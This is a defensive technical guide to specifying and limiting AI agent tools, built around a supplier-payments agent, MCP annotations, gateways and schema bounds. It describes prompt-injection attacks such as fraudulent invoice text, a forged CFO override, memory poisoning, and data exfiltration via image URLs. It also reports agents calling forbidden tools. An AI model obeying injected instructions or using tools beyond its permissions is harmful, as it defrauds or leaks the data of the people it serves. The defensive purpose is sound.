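# Specifying and bounding the tools of AI agents, and auditing them before deployment

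## How agents call tools and where a limit can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are functions that search a database, read a file, send a message or move money. The model itself produces only text and can affect the outside world only through tools, so an agent's safety depends heavily on which tools it has, which values they accept and what their code does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on other systems.

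In this example, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An employee asks the agent to settle the invoices due this week, and the agent has five tools for the task.

| Tool | What it does | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| `search_invoices` | Finds invoices in the accounting system | Exposes prices and bank details that have nothing to do with the task |
| `read_invoice_file` | Opens an invoice and returns its text | Opens a file that is no invoice, such as a payroll sheet; puts outsiders' text in front of the model |
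| `pay_supplier` | Transfers money from the company's account | Pays the wrong account, the wrong amount, or the same invoice twice |
| `send_email` | Sends a message from the company's address | Sends confidential data out, or misleads a supplier in the company's name |
| `write_report` | Saves a summary of the payments | Overwrites an earlier record, or leaves a payment out |

The last three are write operations, meaning they change something. `read_invoice_file` passes text written by suppliers straight to the model, a risk that reviewers can easily miss because the tool changes nothing.

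### The agent loop

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes tool calling as a loop between an agent, *A*, and its environment, *E*. The agent starts from the user's request, *o*₀. At step *i* it takes the latest observation and produces an action, *c*ᵢ = *A*(*o*ᵢ₋₁). If the action is a tool call, a program runs the tool in the environment and returns the result as the next observation, *o*ᵢ = *E*(*c*ᵢ). If the call fails, the observation includes the error message. The loop ends when the agent signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps.

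The model needs to know what it can call, so the program first gives it a definition of each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the parameters. For `pay_supplier` the definition could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_supplier",
  "description": "Pay one supplier invoice by bank transfer.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
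      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_eur": { "type": "number" },
      "iban": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice_id", "amount_eur", "iban"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

To pay an invoice, the model emits the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The program wraps them in a request (real requests also carry protocol metadata, which the example omits):

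```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_supplier",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "S-0482",
      "invoice_id": "INV-2291",
      "amount_eur": 4120.00,
      "iban": "DE89370400440532013000"
    }
  }
}
```

The model produces structured text, which an ordinary program then acts on or rejects. Because the model never runs the tool itself, limits can be enforced outside it. The schema above is a weak limit because it fixes only the type of each value. It accepts a payment of 4,120,000 euros as readily as one of 4,120, and it accepts any account number.

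Both snippets follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and runs either on the user's machine or as a remote service. An MCP client connects to exactly one server, fetches its list of tools and passes on the calls. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) places the clients inside a host, the application that the user runs, and makes the host responsible for security policy and consent. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server gets only the information it needs. This is good for privacy, but it also means a server cannot determine why a call was made.

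The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification leaves many decisions to the developers who implement it. It requires servers to validate all inputs but only recommends that a person be able to deny a call. A tool's definition may also include annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that describe the tool's behaviour but do not restrict it.

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task, such as how a particular company matches invoices to purchase orders. The model receives these instructions as text, alongside everything else it reads.

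### Why the model's own compliance is not a limit

The easiest way to limit an agent is to state the limits in its prompt. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested this on 200 tasks that tempt a model to use a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to ignore its access controls and issue a $5,000 refund. When three models could see every tool and had no guidance, they picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others reduced the rate to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

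These are small or older models, Uppala tried only one prompt template, and the test forced the models to call a tool. On a separate set of requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, Uppala let the models decline. Haiku made no call in 99% of those cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. So the 11.5% probably overstates what Haiku would do in ordinary use, and a current frontier model may well do better. But an operator cannot tell from a model's general ability how reliably it will obey such a list, and obeying it most of the time is a poor standard for payments.

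In prompt injection, a more serious problem than error, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. An invoice might contain a sentence telling the agent to pay a different account. David C explains why this is so hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker's data runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model has no such distinction, because it processes both instructions and invoice text as tokens from which it predicts the next one. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

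*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew which tool call they were trying to cause, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to the rates in ordinary use. But two details are directly relevant to payments. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current task, and a successful attack usually had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the same contest by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation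 (CAISI), adds that more capable models were not always more robust.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These are the developer's figures for its own model, and an attacker who can send a company invoices can make 15 attempts. More training does not reliably help. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

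A misled model can cause a loss because the tool runs with permissions the attacker lacks. When `pay_supplier` executes, it uses the company's access to the bank, no matter whose words prompted the call. Computer security calls this the confused deputy, a term from a 1988 article by N. Hardy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies the term to agent software, and *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact condition. Let *R* be the set of permissions. A confused deputy occurs when (user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*, and the agent accesses the resource for that user. In the framework's example, an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database gets the figures by asking an agent that is. Injection is worse because the person behind the request is not a user at all. Surapani and colleagues describe it as untrusted content borrowing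 the authority of the human who set the task.

David C relays a design rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Taken literally, this rule would stop the supplier-payments agent from doing its job, because it couldn't pay anything once it had read an invoice. A company that wants such an agent has to assume that somebody will one day redirect the model, and restrict what the model can do when that happens.

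### Least privilege and default deny

Two principles govern those restrictions. The first, least privilege, is that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. J. H. Saltzer and M. D. Schroeder set it out in 1975. An agent summarising last month's payments, for example, needs `search_invoices` and `write_report`, but `pay_supplier` should not be available to it at all.

Default deny means that a call fails unless a rule allows it. The alternative is to list forbidden calls and allow everything else. If a developer then adds a tool and nobody writes a rule for it, the agent can use it freely. Under default deny, the agent can't use the new tool until someone writes a rule allowing it. The agent will sometimes fail at legitimate work because a rule is missing, but for a tool that moves money, this is clearly better than letting the agent use it without restriction.

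### Six places where a limit can sit

A limit can be placed at six points between the user's request and its effect: the prompt, the generation of the call, a gateway, the tool's code, the credentials the tool uses, and the operating system and network. These points differ in the information available to a check and in how they fail. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, ranks organisations on five levels of maturity. Organisations that leave authorisation to the agent's own reasoning are at the lowest level, and a gateway that denies calls by default appears only at level four.

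The **prompt** has the richest context because it sits alongside the user's request, the invoices and all earlier results. It can therefore express limits that no one could write as a formal rule, such as "ask if an invoice looks odd". These limits make a bad call less likely but cannot block it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted forged records in agents' memory that told them to delete files. The failures largely disappeared under system prompts that granted read-only access and prohibited deletion. Leong's additional prompt-level defences worked on some models but not others, and an attacker who adapted could get round them. These results are from the paper's October revision, which withdrew several claims made in the August version.

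**Constrained generation** acts while the model is writing the call. Models produce text one token at a time, and the software that runs them can exclude every token that would break the tool's schema. This prevents missing fields, invented parameters and words in place of numbers. The check uses only the schema and the text generated so far, so it would allow a correctly formatted payment to a thief's account.

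A **gateway** is a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call against a policy, the set of rules that decides which calls may proceed. It can see the tool's name, the argument values and the identity behind the call, and injected text cannot override its policy. Uppala built a gateway that removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it, then checks each call in case the model calls a tool that was not on the list. Forbidden calls fell to zero, which the design ensures for any model, provided that the policy and the list of tools are sound. The median check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine. Uppala wrote in May 2026 that MCP had no native means of restricting tools by role. The July version of the specification lets a server vary its list according to the caller's authorisation, but does not require this.

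Filtering tools by name is too coarse for an agent that has to make payments. Shi and colleagues also check the arguments passed to each tool. On AgentDojo, a standard test suite, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without their rules and 1.0% with them. On a second suite, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Such suites become outdated quickly, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have beaten defences that once had a reported attack success rate of zero.

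A gateway's main limitation is that it cannot check the purpose of a call. Leong's external monitor checked deletions against a token that covered certain files, and in 1,350 sandbox trials no file outside that scope was deleted (750 of those trials ended before any model call). But when an intermediary held a valid token, it induced deletions inside the scope in 31 of 42 trials. The payments agent has the same weakness. If the rules allow payments of up to 5,000 euros to known suppliers, the gateway will let through a 4,900-euro payment to one of them even if nothing is owed.

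The **tool's own code** can catch some of what a gateway misses, because it can look things up in the company's records. `pay_supplier` can look up invoice INV-2291, compare the amount, confirm that nobody has paid it yet and use the bank account on file whatever the call contains. AWS warns that developers commonly validate what users type but trust the values that the model generates. The code has no access to the conversation, so it cannot check whether the employee wanted this invoice paid today. The checks also depend on the tool's author, who may leave them out through carelessness or malice.

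**Credentials** are the keys and accounts a tool uses to reach other systems. If `search_invoices` logs in with a read-only database account, the database will refuse a deletion even if every earlier check has failed. The other system can check which account made a request and what operation it requested, but not why, so it cannot prevent misuse of a permission that the account legitimately has. For example, an agent with a bank key that allows supplier payments could still pay the wrong supplier.

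The last place to enforce a limit is the **operating system and network**. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running a program, can confine a tool to one folder and cut off its egress (network traffic to outside destinations). In August 2026 the developer Simon Willison endorsed running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted egress and keeping keys and cloud credentials out of it. His argument followed an attack in which an agent's automated safety check let a malware process start and then blocked the command to stop it. Checks at this level work with files, processes and network addresses, not invoices. If `pay_supplier` is allowed to connect to the bank, these checks can't separate bad payments from good ones.

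Enforcing limits in only one place is not enough, and builders of production agents seem to recognize this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that a typical product combines two or three layers of enforcement. Claude Code, for example, uses both a blocklist in the application and an operating-system sandbox.

### Limiting the request and checking the tool

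Most of these limits restrict the calls an agent may make, but don't check whether the tool does only what it is supposed to do. For example, `read_invoice_file` might return the right text and also upload a copy to a server that its developer controls. The gateway would be right to pass the call, since both the tool and the arguments were permitted, but the data would still leave the company. To find this out before launch, somebody has to read the tool's code and description, run it in isolation, and compare its connections and writes with what it is supposed to need. An audit showing that `pay_supplier` works as described still doesn't prevent the agent from using it to pay the wrong account.

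The text that comes with a tool needs checking as much as the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study of 542,207 open-source components by Ox Security, a vendor that sells products in this field. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (injection hidden in a tool's own description), and 16% ran code on installation or import. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code on installation or import. These percentages cover only flagged packages, so they don't measure how common bad packages are. The study also found that 67% of the servers ran on their publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer cannot verify the running code or sandbox it.

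## Listing what each tool may and may not do

A rule that checks calls and an audit that checks code both need a written account of what the tool is for. Without one, a reviewer who sees `write_report` open a network connection can't tell whether it is supposed to. One page per tool is enough. To write these pages, a company lists its agent's tools, sorts their operations by effect, splits the tools that mix effects, and then records each tool's limits.

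### Taking the inventory

The inventory starts with each MCP server's list of tools. Because that list can depend on the caller's authorisation, whoever takes the inventory should log in with the credential the agent will use. An administrator's account might return more tools than the agent will have, and a test account might return fewer. The inventory should also record the server's address next to each tool's name, because two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, and Model Context Protocol warns that the names servers give themselves may not be unique either.

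Many host applications have their own tools, such as a command shell or a file editor, that do not appear in any server's list. These tools matter at least as much as the listed ones, because an agent with an unrestricted shell can do almost anything its user account can do.

Skills are harder to list than tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, a report on a whitepaper by the vendor Noma Security, explains that a defender can watch a tool call's parameters and response, but the effect of a skill's text depends on the rest of the conversation, so nobody can list everything it does. The inventory can at least record a skill's scripts and the tools its instructions tell the agent to use. Noma also found that a typical enterprise has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, so a first inventory will probably be longer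 than its author expects.

### Sorting operations by effect

Each operation can do up to four things: read data, add something new, change or delete something that exists, and reach a system outside the company. The payments agent's tools sort as follows.

| Tool | Reads | Adds | Alters or deletes | Reaches outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_invoices` | Invoice records | | | |
| `read_invoice_file` | Invoice files | | | |
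| `pay_supplier` | Invoice and supplier records | A bank transfer | The invoice's status | The bank |
| `send_email` | | A message | | Any email address |
| `write_report` | | A file | An earlier report, if it reuses the file name | |

The reviewer should fill in this table from what the code could do, because tool names can be misleading. `write_report` sounds as if it only adds a file, but it could also replace last week's report.

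Adding is usually safer than deleting, because someone can remove a mistaken record later. Payments and emails also count as additions, but the company can't undo them without the recipient's help, so they should need the same approval as deletions.

A tool that mixes effects is hard to control. Suppose `write_report` took a `mode` argument with the values "create", "replace" and "delete". A rule based on the tool's name would have to allow all three or none, and the tool's label would have to describe its worst mode. It would be better to split it into three tools and give the agent only the one that creates reports. StackOne, a vendor of ready-made tools for agents, has built its catalogue this way since July 2026. Each action declares an effect (read, write, delete, search or execute), and software derives the tool's MCP labels from that effect. Developers can still set the labels by hand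 where a single effect doesn't fit.

`pay_supplier` is one of the cases that don't fit. It sends a transfer and marks the invoice as paid. If the company split it into two tools, the agent could mark an invoice as paid without paying it, or pay it without marking it as paid, which could lead to a second payment. Effects that must happen together should stay in one tool.

### The specification sheet

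The sheet records seven things for each tool. The entries below are for the two tools that leave a lasting record of the agent's work.

| | `pay_supplier` | `write_report` |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay one approved, unpaid invoice to the supplier that issued it | Save one summary of the payments made in one run |
| Allowed operations | Read the invoice and the supplier's record; submit one transfer; mark the invoice as paid | Create one new file in the payment-reports folder |
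| Forbidden operations | Pay an account that is not on the supplier's record; pay an invoice twice; set up a recurring payment; create or edit a supplier | Overwrite, rename or delete a file; write to any other folder; send the report anywhere |
| Data touched | Reads amounts, invoice status and bank details, all confidential; changes invoice status | Writes supplier names, invoice numbers and amounts; reads nothing |
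| Destinations | The bank's payment service; the accounting database | The internal file server |
| Credential | A bank key that can submit only single transfers from one account; a database login that can change only an invoice's status | An account that can create files in one folder but not change or delete them |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Financial controller |

The entries have to be specific enough for someone to find a violation. "Handles supplier payments" is too vague to be a useful purpose, because a payment to the wrong account also fits it. If the entry is "One approved, unpaid invoice", a tester can try an unapproved invoice, a paid one, and two at once. The operations rows later become rules that a gateway checks on every call, and an auditor compares the data and destinations rows with the tool's behaviour in a sandbox. Limits on single values, such as a maximum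 payment, need more detail than this kind of sheet can hold.

Some operations are forbidden because of real or plausible frauds. Noma's whitepaper, as Help Net Security summarises it, describes an insider who edits an agent's long-term memory so that it schedules small recurring transfers that look routine. The company in the example has no reason to let its agent set up recurring payments, so the sheet forbids them and the bank key shouldn't permit them.

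For the credential row, Noma suggests asking whether the agent uses a shared or per-user identity, whether its credentials fit the task or come from a wider role, and whether they expire. A common failure is a permanent service account with broad access. For `write_report`, a narrowly scoped credential can enforce most of the limits on the sheet, since an account that can't change existing files can't overwrite an old report.

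The owner is the person who is responsible for the sheet and approves changes to it. The two tools have different owners because people will use the report to check the payments, and whoever is responsible for the payments shouldn't also control the report.

Filling in the sheet also exposes a weakness in `write_report`. The tool reads nothing and saves whatever summary the model gives it, so a misled model could leave out a payment. File permissions can't prevent this. The company could instead have the tool take its list of payments from the accounting database, but that would mean changing the data row, the destinations row and the credential, which is easier to do before launch.

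### One general tool or several narrow ones

The accounting system is a database, so the company could replace `search_invoices` with a tool that runs any database query. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents one such tool, `execute_sql`, for Google's BigQuery data warehouse. The caller supplies a project and a free-text query, which can be anything BigQuery supports. Google's examples include inserting a row, deleting rows and dropping a dataset. An accurate "allowed operations" entry for this tool would be "whatever the credential permits".

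Such a tool is hard to check because a gateway has to parse each query and work out which tables and rows it would affect. For a call to `search_invoices` with a supplier number and a due date, the gateway only has to compare two values. Human approvers also struggle with SQL, since few people can spot a harmful query in a pop-up window at the end of the day. Narrow tools are easier to audit too. An auditor can test every operation of `search_invoices` in an afternoon, but could never test every possible SQL query.

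Google advises people to use a second tool, `execute_sql_readonly`, where they can. This prevents deletions, but does much less to prevent the harm that `search_invoices` could do in the example, which is to expose prices and bank details unrelated to the task. A read-only query can still read every supplier's account number, so the company would also need a database login restricted to the relevant columns.

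Narrow tools are less flexible than broad ones. If an employee asks which suppliers have raised their prices fastest, a model with `execute_sql` can write the query at once, while a model with `search_invoices` may have to fetch hundreds of records, or may be unable to answer until somebody builds another tool. Long lists of tools also cause problems. In August 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol pointed out that a model connected to a server with a hundred tools has to take in the entire list before the user has asked anything, and that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. The maintainers have started work on a way for servers to reveal their tools gradually.

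Two operations should be separate tools if the company would give them different credentials, approval rules or owners. Otherwise they can share one. It makes no sense to split tools as finely as possible. Narrow tools suit the payments agent because it does the same few things every week, but an analyst exploring last year's spending would do better with read-only SQL on a copy of the data without bank details.

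### Why the allowed list has to decide

The sheet lists both allowed and forbidden operations, but the company should permit only those on the allowed list. This is default deny, applied to the operations within a tool. If the company instead blocked only the forbidden operations, the agent could also perform any of the tool's operations that are on neither list.

The difference shows when *O* grows. Suppose the company gives the agent `execute_sql` and forbids deleting rows and dropping tables. The agent can still use an update to set every invoice amount to zero, because nobody listed updates. The tool accepts any query that BigQuery supports, so each new feature that Google adds enlarges *O* \ *F*, even if the company changes nothing. Engineers say that such a list fails open, whereas an allowed list fails closed, because *O* ∩ *A* stays within *A* whatever Google adds.

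People also notice gaps in an allowed list sooner, because an employee whose task fails will complain, while a gap in a forbidden list may go unnoticed until it causes a loss.

An allowed list protects less when its entries are loosely worded. If the sheet for `write_report` allowed "Write files", the tool could overwrite every report in the folder, and the list would still technically fail closed. The forbidden row is therefore worth keeping, because filling it in makes the author think of the harmful cases a loose permission would let through, and testers can use it as a list of calls that must fail.

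### What MCP's labels can and cannot do

Since March 2025, a tool's definition in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can include four annotations about the tool's behaviour. The table combines the definitions of these annotations with example client decisions from a March 2026 post by the MCP project.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Client decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Whether to skip the confirmation prompt |
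| `destructiveHint` | The tool may alter or delete things, as opposed to only adding them | true | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities | true | Whether to examine the output for untrusted content |

According to the protocol's schema reference, the destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults describe the worst case, so an unlabelled tool counts as one that modifies things, may destroy them, isn't safe to retry and interacts with external systems. Two of the four defaults are "true", so a programmer who treats a missing label as "false" gets those two wrong. Google's labels for `execute_sql` match the defaults, so a client that follows the specification would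 treat the tool the same way without them.

For `pay_supplier`, the idempotent hint matters most. If the bank's reply gets lost, the client can't determine whether the payment went through. When the hint is set to true, the client may send the call again, and the supplier may be paid twice unless the tool refuses to pay an invoice that has already been paid. The developer should test that refusal before setting the hint to true.

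The vocabulary doesn't cover `read_invoice_file` well. The tool opens files on the company's server, so a developer could reasonably set `openWorldHint` to false, but outsiders wrote the text in those files. Model Context Protocol notes that "external" can mean different things depending on where the server runs, and recommends treating anything that counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. That advice doesn't help with a file that arrived from outside last week and has been in an internal folder since. The "data touched" row of the sheet should therefore include who wrote the data as well as what it contains.

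The people who designed the annotations disagreed about whether such labels are useful. A dishonest developer can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

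As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol project calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and lets each client set how much to rely on them based on the information it has about the server.

Hosmer's position on the four behavioural hints follows from their defaults. A client that applies these defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case, so a label confirming the worst case adds no information. A label marking the tool as safe is the kind a dishonest developer would forge. The client should therefore not act on any behavioural label from an untrusted server. Hosmer's case is weaker for the title, since a false title does little more than display a bad name.

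The compromise leaves open how a client decides which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust any server that a user has installed. The requirement to distrust hints by default therefore has little effect, because somebody has installed almost every server in use. A company can do better by trusting the labels on servers that its own staff wrote and reviewed, and treating everything else as unlabelled.

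The post proposes testing whether a new annotation is a hint or a contract, and the same test works for any line of a specification sheet. A hint informs a decision and is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A contract has to be true for anything to depend on it, so something must enforce it. "`write_report` never overwrites a file" is a contract because the company will rely on old reports being intact, so file permissions should enforce it. "Needs no confirmation" can remain a hint if the worst outcome of a wrong label is an unwanted file. The charter of Model Context Protocol's security group follows the same division, leaving the design of labels to another group and naming interceptors, components that inspect messages between client and server, as the main place to enforce security decisions at run time.

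### Where the proposals for richer labels stand

Several groups want more detailed tool labels, and five proposals were open in March 2026. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while using MCP in production. Other proposals would label tools that handle secrets or whose output may be unsafe.

None of the proposed new tool annotations has been added to the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up an interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom, and listed four related proposals, all still drafts. One would add a check before a call, so that a tool with several modes could have different labels for different arguments. The group can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the revisions in the July specification,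 contains no change to tool annotations, and in late November the protocol's index of proposals had no new tool annotation among those accepted or final.

Progress on behavioural labels for tools looks unlikely before spring. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, sets a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next specification. It does not list these labels among its deliverables, though it allows for unlisted work. The planned work on annotations concerns labels for content, such as its intended audience, and the maintainers may drop even those because few developers use them. Older proposals remain valid but need a sponsor and a place in the review queue before their next formal review.

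MCP lets developers attach extra fields to a tool under a private prefix, so a company that wants richer labels now can add its own and have its gateway read them. Other companies' software will ignore these fields, but that matters little for an internal payments agent.

### Risk in combinations of tools

Each sheet describes one tool, but some of the worst outcomes require several. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Whoever writes the untrusted content can instruct the model to fetch the private data and send it out. This attack fails if any of the three is missing, because there is no private data to steal, the attacker can't reach the model, or the model can't send the data out.

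One server can supply all three. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had found. In other cases the user assembles the combination. The Model Context Protocol project describes a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. Because people routinely mix tools from several servers, the post treats risk as a property of the session, so the safety of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can call.

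The ForcedLeak attack comes closest to the payments example. According to Help Net Security, the attacker submitted instructions through a public web form, and they were saved in a customer record at Salesforce. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the record, the agent treated the text as authoritative, looked up sensitive records and leaked them through the address of an image. An accounting system has the same weakness, because suppliers write the invoices that the company keeps as its own records.

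According to Noma's whitepaper, half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. The figure comes from a security vendor's analysis of hundreds of popular servers and skills, and it doesn't measure how common the combination is among all servers. It also counts only combinations within a single server. Agents that use several servers have more ways to end up with all three capabilities, so the share could well be higher for whole sessions.

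The payments agent has all three. `search_invoices` and `read_invoice_file` give it confidential prices and bank details, `read_invoice_file` exposes it to text from suppliers, and `send_email` lets it email anyone. `search_invoices` may also expose it to untrusted content if its results include a description field that suppliers fill in.

One remedy is to reduce the agent's permissions during a session. The Model Context Protocol post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested that once a session has taken in untrusted content, the software should block any action that could send data out, or require a person to approve it. This is a good rule for an assistant that occasionally reads a suspicious web page. But the payments agent opens a supplier's invoice at the start of nearly every run, so the rule would apply almost all the time, and employees would soon approve emails without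 reading them.

It is better to remove `send_email`, because settling an invoice doesn't require a free-form email. If suppliers expect notice of a payment, an ordinary program can send a fixed message with the invoice number and amount to the address on file, without a model choosing the recipient or the wording. The other tools then need checking for less obvious ways to leak data. Willison points out that loading an image or offering a link for someone to click can also send data to an attacker, so `write_report` should save plain text, without images or links.

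Removing `send_email` helps protect the company's data but doesn't prevent payment fraud. For that, an attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that pays, and an agent that pays invoices has both. The company should therefore separate `read_invoice_file` from `pay_supplier`. A model whose only tool is `read_invoice_file` returns the invoice number, date and amount, and ordinary code rejects anything that isn't a number or a date in the expected form. The agent that pays receives only those three values, with none of the supplier's text. It keeps `pay_supplier`, `write_report` and `search_invoices`, with free-text fields removed from the search results. A fraudulent invoice can still produce a false amount, so `pay_supplier` needs its own check against the company's records.

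## Setting the range of each parameter

The specification sheet limits `pay_supplier` to one approved, unpaid invoice per call. Before a program can enforce that, someone has to decide what an invoice number looks like, how large a payment may be and which records the tool must check. Each limit on the form or size of a value takes one line in the tool's schema. Limits that depend on the company's records, on earlier calls or on where a value came from take more work. They also matter more against an attacker, because every value in a fraudulent call can have an ordinary form and size.

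### What a schema can limit

JSON Schema is a standard vocabulary for describing structured data. The Model Context Protocol uses its 2020-12 version unless a tool's definition names another. Seven JSON Schema keywords can set most of the limits a parameter needs.

| Keyword | Effect | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Fixes the kind of value | Both `number` and `integer` accept negative values |
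| `enum` | Accepts only the listed values | The list needs updating when the business changes |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Set the lowest and highest number | They have no effect on text, so `type` has to be there too |
| `pattern` | Requires text to match a regular expression, a formula for the form of a text | A match anywhere in the text counts, unless the pattern starts with `^` and ends with `$` |
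| `maxLength` | Limits the number of characters | It puts no limit on which characters |
| `additionalProperties` | If false, rejects parameters that the schema doesn't list | The default accepts them |

The first schema for `pay_supplier` fixed only the type of each value, including the amount in euros and the account number (`iban`). A tighter one could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
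  "properties": {
    "supplier_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^S-[0-9]{4}$",
      "maxLength": 6
    },
    "invoice_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{4,6}$",
      "maxLength": 10
    },
    "amount_cents": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 1,
      "maximum": 500000
    }
  },
  "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice_id", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
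}
```

The biggest improvement is the removal of `iban`. No pattern can establish that an account belongs to a supplier, so the tool now takes the account from the supplier's record instead of from the model. The amount could also be removed, since the invoice record contains it, but keeping it lets a gateway without access to the accounting system apply a cap. A difference between the amount in the call and the amount in the record is also a useful warning.

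The amount is now in whole cents to avoid rounding errors, and the parameter's name includes the unit. The maximum is 500,000 cents (5,000 euros), and an employee makes any larger payment without the agent. If the company wants the agent to prepare larger payments for approval, the schema needs a higher maximum, and the 5,000-euro threshold belongs in the gateway. The patterns already limit the text's length, but the two `maxLength` lines still block long text if a later change to a pattern introduces a mistake.

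Read-only tools need bounds too. `search_invoices` could have a `status` parameter with an `enum` of "approved" and "paid", and a limit of 50 results, so that one call can't return the whole supplier list. When the tool truncates a result, its output should include a notice, because the agent might otherwise treat 50 invoices as all of them. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends logging every truncation for the same reason.

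### Strict tool use

Models usually follow a tool's schema, but ordinary generation doesn't force them to. Providers can enforce the schema by constraining how the model generates tool calls, which they call strict tool use. The provider's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the tool's name is then always valid and the arguments always match the schema. In Anthropic's example, a booking tool needs a number of passengers, and the constraint makes the model write the number 2 where it might otherwise write "two", or "2" as text.

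OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a GPT-4o model from August 2024 matched complex schemas in 100% of OpenAI's tests with Structured Outputs, while an older GPT-4 model scored under 40%. The constraint alone doesn't account for the whole gap, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a public beta of its version in November 2025, and the feature left beta in February 2026.

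Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema. The table compares Anthropic's and Google's *Structured outputs*, both as of October 2026, and OpenAI's, as of August.

| Keyword | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| `enum` | Yes, but capital letters may differ | Yes, up to 1,000 values in a schema | Yes |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `pattern` | Simple patterns | Yes | Not listed |
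| `maxLength` | No | Not listed | Not listed |
| `additionalProperties` | Must be false | Must be false | True, false or a schema |

AWS documents the same gaps in numeric and length limits for Bedrock, its service for running models. Google's column describes formatted responses. For tool parameters, Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* lists only types, descriptions, enums and required fields, so a developer should test whether Gemini stays within a `maximum` in a tool call before relying on it. OpenAI doesn't support `pattern`, `minimum` or `maximum` for models that a customer has fine-tuned, for example on its own invoices.

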